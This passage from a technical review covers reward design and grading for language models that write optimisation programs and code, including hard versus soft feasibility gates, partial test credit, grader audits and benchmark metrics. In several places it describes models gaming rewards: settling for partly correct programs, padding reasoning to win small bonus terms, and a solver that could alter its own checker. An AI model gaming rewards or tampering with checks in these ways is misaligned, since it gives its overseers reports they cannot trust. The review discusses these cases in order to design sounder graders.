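| Change to the hard-gate recipe | Mean pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 97.8% |
| Soft gate | 57.4% |
| Penalty for writing similar programs | 61.3% |
| Shorter prompt | 64.4% |
| Bonus for beating the greedy solver | 65.3% |
| Different scaling of the objective | 70.4% |
| No points for code structure | 74.8% |

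Shortening the prompt lowered the pass rate by 33 points, even though prompt length is unrelated to credit for infeasible programs. The original recipe may be fragile, in which case part of the soft gate's failure could come from making any change to the recipe.

The change in scaling is the most worrying one. The researchers kept the hard gate but raised their estimate of the best possible objective, which made the objective part of the reward smaller. Two of the three seeds then fell to pass rates of 57.5% and 55.2%, about the same as the soft gate's average, while the third reached 98.5%. So a hard gate isn't enough on its own, and three seeds are not many when results can differ by over 40 points.

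The comparison of gates also covers only one problem and one model. Massoudi and colleagues used the same reward structure for job-shop scheduling, where the model found feasible schedules for 99.3% of instances, but they report no soft-gate run for that problem. The large gap in pass rates still makes the hard gate the better starting point for a similar project. A few larger deductions would be worth testing before ruling out soft gates.

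### When a group contains no feasible program

Under a hard gate, a group with no feasible programs gives the model no objective values to compare. The usual concern is that this will happen early in training. Massoudi and colleagues checked by rerunning the training with more detailed logs. Of 1,284 groups, 85.83% contained at least one feasible program. The average number of feasible programs rose from 23 out of 64 early in training to 51 late in training.

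Large groups help a lot here. If each sample has the same independent chance of being feasible, these are the chances that a group contains at least one feasible sample:

| Chance per sample | Group of 8 | Group of 16 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 4% | 28% | 48% | 93% |
| 20% | 83% | 97% | Almost 100% |

A hard gate that works with 64 samples per problem might therefore leave a model very little to learn from when there are only 8.

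The table is too optimistic because real problems differ in difficulty. In the logged runs, 59% of programs were feasible. If every problem had the same chance of a feasible program, a group of 64 with no feasible programs would practically never occur, but about one group in seven had none. That share hardly changed during training, and late in the run these groups contained about two thirds of the remaining infeasible programs. The model was improving on problems it could already solve sometimes, and the objective part of the reward didn't help on the rest.

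One remedy is to train on easier problems. *NP-Engine* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer ten kinds of hard optimisation problem without writing a program. An infeasible answer gets −1.5, however close it is to being feasible. A feasible answer gets a ratio between 0 and 1 that compares it with a conventional solver's answer. A separate format reward adds or subtracts 1.

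This reward penalizes every infeasible answer equally, however small the violation, so the model needs some problems on which it can find feasible answers. The training set mixes easy, medium and hard instances, and the main recipe starts with the easy ones. In tests on the travelling salesman problem alone, feasible answers rose from 4% to between 97% and 100% with every mix, even when the easy instances did not come first. The mix may have been enough, or the flat penalty may hinder training less than expected.

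Over all ten problems, feasible answers rose from 29.6% to 93.1%. The average quality, counting infeasible answers as 0, rose from 14.6% to 46.6% of the conventional solver's. Dividing quality by feasibility gives about 49% before training and 50% after, so nearly all the improvement came from feasibility. The trained model gives feasible answers to harder instances, which could hide some improvement in quality. But the result also fits the reward. A feasible answer scores at least 1.5 points more than an infeasible one, while the whole range of quality spans only 1 point, so in a group with both kinds of answer, most of the advantage comes from being feasible. The researchers didn't test another penalty, so we can't tell whether a smaller one would have produced better answers.

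Another remedy is to train the model to produce feasible answers before reward-based training starts. Jiang and colleagues first trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate 500,000 solver solutions for each of seven problems. After this step, the model gave feasible answers in 54% to 100% of cases, depending on the problem. Many of its infeasible answers broke a limit slightly, for example with a route a little longer than allowed.

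Their GRPO reward adds points for each satisfied constraint to

α / (1 + gap)

where the gap is the shortfall from the reference solution and α sets the importance of the objective. As written, the formula gives these points to any answer in the right format, which makes it a soft gate, but a later passage treats them as zero for infeasible answers. Either way, feasibility rose from 54% to 92% on a problem about visiting places within a travel limit, and from 59% to 80% on vehicle routing.

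If infeasible answers did receive the objective points, a break-even calculation suggests why this could have been harmless. An infeasible route 2% better than the reference gets 1.02α, and a feasible one 5% worse gets 0.95α, so the feasible route scores higher if satisfying the constraint earns more than 0.07α. In Massoudi and colleagues' problem, breaking one constraint can change the objective far more, so the same kind of reward can fail there unless the deduction is much larger.

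### Credit for passing some of the tests

When the constraints are the tests in a test suite, there is often no separate objective, so the only choice is how much partial credit to give a program that fails some tests. The two studies of this question reached opposite conclusions.

*COBALT* trains models on programming-contest problems with GRPO, using 16 samples per prompt. After each attempt, the model sees one failing test and tries again. Because models in the preliminary studies had settled for partly correct programs, the final reward replaces the share of tests passed with steps:

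| Tests passed | Reward |
|---|---|
| All | 1.0 |
| At least half, but not all | 0.2 |
| Some, but less than half | 0 |
| None | −0.1 |

GRPO's arithmetic shows where this makes a difference. Take a group of four programs that pass 100%, 90%, 20% and 10% of the tests.

| Tests passed | Advantage with share-of-tests reward | Advantage with stepped reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +1.12 | +1.70 |
| 90% | +0.87 | −0.24 |
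| 20% | −0.87 | −0.73 |
| 10% | −1.12 | −0.73 |

In this example, when the group includes the correct program, rewarding the share of tests passed reinforces the 90% program almost as strongly as the correct one, while the stepped reward trains the model to avoid it. Without the correct program in the group, the 90% program has an advantage of about +1.4 under both rewards.

This doesn't hold for every group. If only one of 16 programs is correct and most of the others fail more than half their tests, a program with the 0.2 reward can be slightly above average. But the correct program is then so far above average that it has much more influence on training.

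*COBALT* also keeps some proportional credit by adding 0.1 times the improvement in the share of tests passed over the best earlier attempt. A further bonus of up to 0.1 depends mostly on the length of the model's written reasoning. When every program in a group falls on the same step of the score, only these small terms differ between samples, and GRPO scales those differences up to full size. The model could then be learning mainly to write longer reasoning. An auditor can look for this by checking which term produces most of the variation within each group, since the weights in the formula don't show it.

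Groups with no correct program are less common here because the training data includes only sequences of attempts in which an earlier model solved the problem at least once. The data also excludes problems that this model always solved on the first try, because equal rewards are no more useful when every program is correct than when every program fails.

In *Prompt Optimization for LLM Code Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammadi Esfahani, Kahani and Ajila (2026) found that proportional credit worked better than all-or-nothing reward. Their system trains a small agent to improve the prompt and leaves the code-writing model unchanged. At each step, the agent can keep the prompt as it is, change some of its words or have another model rewrite it.

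The agent's reward is the share of tests that the resulting program passes, with −1 for passing none and −2 for failing to run. The agent learned more slowly and less steadily with an all-or-nothing reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. The paper gives no figures for the all-or-nothing version, so the size of the difference is unknown. The rewards also differ in more than partial credit, since only the first penalizes programs that fail to run or pass no tests.

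Most of the disagreement is probably due to what is being trained. COBALT's models write the code, so they can learn habits that reliably pass only the easy tests. The agent can only choose among three ways of editing a prompt and doesn't see the code or the failed tests, so it has far less opportunity to settle for partly correct programs.

Correct programs were also rare for some of the code-writing models. With the original prompts, the weakest one solved 12.8% of the problems in the main benchmark, so an all-or-nothing reward would have been zero most of the time. The agent learned with PPO, an older method that normally compares rewards with a learned prediction instead of a group average. With PPO, too, a long run of zeros provides little signal for learning.

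Unless later rewards count for much less than earlier ones, the proportional reward still favours staying just short of a solution. The agent receives a reward at every step, and the episode ends as soon as a program passes all the tests. Ten programs that each pass 90% would receive 9 points in total, while a correct program on the first try would receive 1. Mohammadi Esfahani and colleagues count a problem as solved only when every test passes, so this flaw couldn't inflate their results, but it could have made the agent less effective and could matter in another system. Rewarding only improvement over the best earlier attempt would remove the incentive, because ten programs at 90% would then receive 0.9 in total.

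## Accepting a winner and reporting results

An optimiser can use any search score that helps it find good candidates, but the final answer has to pass a test that ignores that score. For example, hybrid genetic search may keep dozens of overloaded routes during a run because combining them could produce a good feasible one. This does no harm as long as none of the overloaded routes is returned as the final answer.

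### Keeping the search score out of the result

For the van, the acceptance test and the choice of winner fit in a few lines:

```
best = none
for each saved candidate:
    if its largest excess is within tolerance:
        if best is none or objective(candidate) > objective(best):
            best = candidate
return best, or "no feasible solution found" if best is none
```

The code uses neither the penalty weight nor the shrinking threshold of the ε-constrained method. It also goes through every saved candidate. If it tested only the candidate with the top search score, then at a penalty weight of 2 it would test B, which fails, and report that it had found nothing even though A was in its database.

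The last line matters if the database contains only B and C. A program that always returns its top-scoring candidate would then give the haulier a load that doesn't fit. It should instead report that the search found no feasible solution, perhaps with C attached and labelled as a near miss.

### Which constraints have a price

Whoever writes the acceptance test must first decide which constraints go into it. Many airlines, for example, charge extra for a suitcase over 23 kilograms and refuse one over 32. A grader for packing suitcases should therefore subtract the fee from the objective between 23 and 32 kilograms and treat 32 as a hard limit.

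| Constraint | What happens if a candidate breaks it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Driver finishes by 5 p.m. | The haulier pays overtime that the driver has agreed to | Price it, up to the legal limit on driving hours |
| Parcel arrives before noon | The haulier pays a late fee set in the contract | Price it |
| No student has three classes in a row | Students have a tiring morning | Price it, if the university accepts that |
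| Van stays under its legal weight | Braking distances grow, and the police may fine the haulier | Hard |
| Circles don't overlap | The result isn't a packing | Hard |
| Sorting program returns a sorted list | Users get wrong answers | Hard |

A constraint violation can legitimately be traded for a better objective value only if the user would knowingly accept the candidate and the people affected by the violation have agreed to the terms. A fine for overloading a van fails the second condition, because the other people on the road never agreed to it. A penalty weight tuned to make the search run well meets neither condition.

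If a violation has a real price, the charge is part of the objective, and the report should itemise it: cargo worth 37, excess charge 4, net value 33. If nobody knows the price, the grader can report the value of the best load at several limits, which for the van is 30 at 10 units, 31 at 11 and 37 at 12. The haulier can then decide whether a bigger van is worth hiring.

### Auditing the grader

An audit can start by planting infeasible candidates that have excellent objective values and should never win. For the van, the obvious choice is a load of every box, worth 90. If the boxes weigh 40 units altogether, this load is 30 units over capacity, which makes it a much easier test than a load just over capacity.

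| Load | Value | Units over | Score at weight 2 | Score at weight 4 | Score at weight 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the best feasible load | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Every box | 90 | 30 | 30 | −30 | −510 |
| Planted near miss | 45 | 1 | 43 | 41 | 25 |

At a penalty weight of 4, the near miss still beats A by 11 points, because its break-even weight is 15. The candidate that loads every box ranks far below A, so an auditor who planted only that one would wrongly conclude that the weight was high enough. It's worth planting violations of several sizes for each constraint, with the smallest just above the tolerance.

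Some searches deliberately give infeasible candidates credit for their objective value, so a plant can rank high without this being a fault. But a plant should never be the final answer. To check this, the auditor should also put the plants into a copy of the program database and run the code that picks and prints the winner. If the plants went into the original database, a language model might build on them.

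The next step is to vary the penalty weight. If the log stores the objective and the violation separately, the auditor can recalculate every search score at weights from zero to a thousand times the current one without new model calls. The candidate with the top search score may change, as it does at a weight of 3.5 in the original van batch. The accepted winner should be A at every weight. If it changes, the acceptance test depends on the penalty weight when it shouldn't.

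Finding out what the search would have found at another penalty weight requires new runs. Recalculating old scores isn't enough, because the old weight affected which candidates the search produced.

The third step is to log the violations among the top scorers (say, the top 20) at regular intervals and check for signs that the penalty weight is too low. The two most useful figures are the share of those candidates that are infeasible and the gap between the best search score and the best accepted objective.

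The log won't show violations that the grader doesn't measure, such as the missing data in the data-transfer task. Someone should also inspect the top few candidates themselves to see what they do, particularly if the objective has suddenly jumped.

### Checking winners with independent code

The last step of the audit is to recheck the winners with code that shares nothing with the optimiser's. Sander's September 2026 circle-packing system does this for every candidate during the run. The solver supplies only centres and radii, and a separate verifier checks, with zero tolerance, that every circle is inside the square and no two overlap. The verifier also adds up the radii itself and shrinks the packing very slightly to remove rounding errors.

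Separate code matters because the checker can miss a bug in code it shares with the solver. If both call a distance function that skips the last circle, the solver can put that circle anywhere and the checker won't detect the error. A program that can import the checker might also change it.

Any checker of this kind is worth testing to confirm that it computes the sum of radii from the packing after the shrink, since that is the packing people will download. A packing with a negative radius would also be a good test case, because Sander's formulation requires every radius to be positive but the four listed checks don't mention this.

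Independent code can still contain the same misreading of the problem, especially if one person or one model wrote both parts, so a check by somebody else helps. Sander submitted the packings to Packomania, a database of best-known packings that Eckard Specht has maintained since 1998. Packomania accepted ten of them as new records, 2.4% to 5.4% above the old ones.

The checker establishes that the packings are valid, but not how much the language model contributed to them. The starting solver had already beaten all ten records before the model changed anything. Across all 12 problem sizes in the run, the model's changes raised the total from 59.39 to 59.98. The ten records improved by 2.59 in total, so those changes account for at most 0.59 of that, or 23%. The records are therefore much weaker evidence for program evolution than the headline suggests. Reporting the starting program's score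 next to the final one makes this easy to see.

Sander's system also keeps the best packing for each number of circles, whichever solver found it. That is the right way to collect packings, but the ten records may come from several solvers, so running the final champion might not reproduce them all.

### Checking a program on new inputs

A packing needs only one check, but a program has to give feasible answers to new inputs. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie et al., 2025) builds a benchmark from 40 contests run by AtCoder, a Japanese programming site, in which people write programs for hard optimisation problems. An AI system can run its code on sample inputs any number of times within the time limit, and it can generate more inputs. Submitting a final program ends the session and starts a private evaluation, which decides the result.

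In the original contests, entrants get feedback on a hidden set of 50 to 300 inputs while they work. Long contests, which last one or two weeks, use a different, larger set for the final ranking. Four-hour contests use the same small set for the final ranking, so entrants can tune their programs a little to the inputs that decide the result.

How many new inputs are enough depends on how much failure the user can tolerate. If a program gives feasible answers to all n of them, the highest failure rate that is still compatible with this at 95% confidence is

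1 − 0.05^(1/n)

That is 45% for 5 inputs, 5.8% for 50, and 1% for 300. The formula assumes the inputs are typical and the search hasn't used them. If a loop tried a hundred programs and kept one because it passed those 50 inputs, the true failure rate could be higher than 5.8%.

*HeuriGym* (2025) is a benchmark in which language models write programs for nine kinds of optimisation problem. It gives the models feedback on about five small instances per problem, then evaluates their programs on instances at least ten times larger. A program can pass every small instance and still time out on the large ones, and even careful verification on the small instances can't detect this.

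### How a summary can reward infeasibility

Even if every accepted solution is feasible, an average can still favour a method that often fails to find one. *HeuriGym* uses three measures that show how this happens. Suppose a method attempts N instances and finds feasible solutions for F of them. On each of those F instances, c is the cost of the method's solution and c* is the cost of an expert's.

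quality = average of min(1, c*/c) over the F feasible instances

yield = F / N

index = (1 + β²) × quality × yield / (β² × quality + yield)

With the default β = 1, the index is the harmonic mean of quality and yield. Here are two methods, each tried on 100 instances.

| Method | Yield | Quality | Index, β = 1 | Index, β = 2 | Index, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
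| S | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

S ranks first on quality alone, but R ranks first on the default index. S might even be the same method as R. If R's 35 worst feasible solutions have an average quality of 0.27, deleting them leaves 60 solutions with an average of 0.95, which are S's figures. Anyone who reports only average quality can therefore raise it by discarding low-quality feasible solutions.

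The parameter β sets how much yield matters relative to quality, with values above 1 favouring yield and values below 1 favouring quality. R and S tie at a β of about 0.78, so β has a break-even value, like a penalty weight. Choosing β therefore means deciding how much quality can make up for a failed instance.

The default setting still allows some of that trade. If R's yield dropped to 0.80 while its quality rose to 0.85, its index would rise from 0.81 to 0.82, even though it would fail on four times as many instances. That may be acceptable to a haulier who can send a van out half empty, but an airline that needs a crew for every flight would want to compare yields first.

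*HeuriGym*'s results include a reversal like the one between R and S. These are the figures for two of the nine models at a sampling temperature of 1 (temperature controls how random a model's output is).

| Model | Yield | Quality | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.477 | 0.769 | 0.503 |
| GPT-o4-mini-high | 0.693 | 0.644 | 0.609 |

Gemini-2.5-Flash has the best quality of the nine models but only the fourth-best index. At a temperature of 0, its yield was 0.661, its quality 0.528 and its index 0.568. Someone judging only by quality would raise the temperature and lose more than a quarter of the feasible solutions. With Gemini-2.5-Pro, the higher temperature lowered both yield and quality, so the trade-off that *HeuriGym* calls fundamental doesn't hold for every model.

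*HeuriGym* calculates the index in that table for each problem and then averages the indices. The result isn't the harmonic mean of the two columns beside it, which would be 0.589 for Gemini-2.5-Flash. The two calculations can give very different results. Suppose a method has a quality of 1 and a yield of 0.2 on one problem, and the reverse on another. Each problem has an index of 0.33, so the average is also 0.33. Averaging quality and yield first gives 0.6 for each, and so an index of 0.6. Averaging the indices is better here, because it doesn't let success on one problem hide failure on the other.

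The cap of 1 on quality serves a similar purpose. Without it, a few solutions with far lower costs than the expert's can make up for many poor ones. At a temperature of 0.5, DeepSeek-V3 has a capped index of 0.332 and LLaMA-4-Maverick has 0.305. Removing the cap leaves DeepSeek-V3's index unchanged and raises LLaMA-4-Maverick's to 0.365, which reverses their order. The cap also limits the damage from a loophole in the cost calculation, since a solution with an impossibly low cost can't count for more than an expert's. But it also hides real improvements on the expert, so *HeuriGym* reports both versions.

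A problem that no model solves needs an explicit scoring rule. None of the nine models found a feasible solution to any of *HeuriGym*'s global routing instances, which involve finding wiring paths across a chip. The quality formula divides by zero when a model finds no feasible solutions. If a script skips such problems, a method can raise its average quality by failing every instance of its worst problem.

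It also matters whether the feasible solutions came from one program. Over ten rounds of revision, GPT-o4-mini-high solved 74.8% of instances at least once, which is the share someone could collect by saving every solution along the way. Its yield was 69.3%, because yield uses only the round with the best index for each problem and so describes the programs they would have at the end.

One can also compare two methods fairly on quality by using only the instances that both solved. This keeps either method from gaining an advantage by failing on hard instances. The shared instances are probably the easier ones, so the report still needs both methods' yields.

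### How contests score incomplete entries

Contest organisers face the same choices, and their rules have to withstand people who are trying to win. In one track of the International Timetabling Competition 2007, entrants assigned university classes to 45 time slots a week. They could leave classes out, but the classes they included had to satisfy every hard constraint, for example that no student has to be in two places at once. The organisers compared timetables by a pair of numbers, lower being better:

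(distance to feasibility, soft cost)

The distance to feasibility is the total number of students in the classes left out. The soft cost adds a point whenever a student has a class in the last slot of a day, has only one class in a day, or has another class after two in a row.

| Timetable | Classes left out | Distance to feasibility | Soft cost | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0 | 900 | First |
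| 2 | Two, with 5 students each | 10 | 2,000 | Second |
| 3 | One, with 12 students | 12 | 300 | Third |

A lower soft cost can never make up for leaving out a class. The ranking is fully lexicographic, so the soft cost also breaks ties between incomplete timetables. The distance is also easy for the university to interpret, because it counts the places in classes that students would lose.

The constrained-optimisation contests at the Congress on Evolutionary Computation (CEC) use mathematical test functions, so they need a more general measure. For a problem with m constraints, the violation is

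v(x) = (sum of all G + sum of all H) / m

For an inequality g(x) ≤ 0, G is the larger of g(x) and 0. For an equality h(x) = 0, H is |h(x)| if that exceeds 0.0001, and 0 otherwise. The formula doesn't put the constraints on a common scale.

The 2017 contest ran each algorithm 25 times on each problem and ranked the algorithms in two ways. The first ranking compared them by the share of runs that found a feasible solution, then by mean violation, then by mean objective. The second compared each algorithm's median solution, with feasible medians first, ordered by objective. Each algorithm's final score was the sum of its ranks from both.

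Suppose algorithm A finds a feasible solution in all 25 runs, with a median cost of 99, and algorithm B does so in 24 runs, with a median cost of 48. A wins the first ranking because it has one more feasible run. B wins the second because its median solution is also feasible and has a lower cost. Each has one first place and one second place, so they tie. Each ranking puts feasibility before cost, but adding the ranks lets a lower median cost make up for a lower success rate.

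AtCoder's Heuristic Contest 020 put complete and incomplete outputs in separate score bands. Imajuku and colleagues class it as a covering problem. Entrants chose the power of 100 broadcasting stations and the cables connecting them, so that a signal reached all K residents as cheaply as possible. An output that reached only n of them scored

1,000,000 × (n + 1) / K

and a complete output scored

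1,000,000 × (1 + 100,000,000 / (cost + 10,000,000))

The second formula appears in AtCoder's *Submission #42715311*, a contestant's program that uses it to guide simulated annealing. An output that misses one resident scores exactly 1 million points. A complete output always scores more than that, whatever its cost; at a cost of 40 million, it scores 3 million. An incomplete output's score rises with each resident it reaches, regardless of cost.

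The bands ensure that a feasible solution outscores an infeasible one within a single test case. But the contest total is a sum over many cases, so a program that produces an infeasible solution in one case can still win overall. Suppose one program reaches everyone in all ten cases at a cost of 40 million each, for a total of 30 million points. Another misses one resident in one case, which earns 1 million points, and reaches everyone in the other nine at a cost of 30 million each, which earns 3.5 million points per case. The second program wins with 32.5 million points. The two would tie if its cost in each of those nine cases were 35 million.

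That may be reasonable in a contest, where one bad case shouldn't ruin an otherwise excellent program's score. A broadcaster with a legal duty to reach every resident couldn't use the winner without checking each output. Reporting the number of incomplete cases next to the total would show which programs completed every case.

Combining results from several contests can change the order again. AtCoder's rating gives extra weight to a competitor's best performances, which encourages people to take risks. In Imajuku and colleagues' 2025 tests, OpenAI's o3 had a rating of 1456, above the human average of 1414, but its average performance per contest was 1044, compared with 1260 for humans. Imajuku and colleagues recommend comparing AI systems by average performance, because one exceptional result can inflate the rating.
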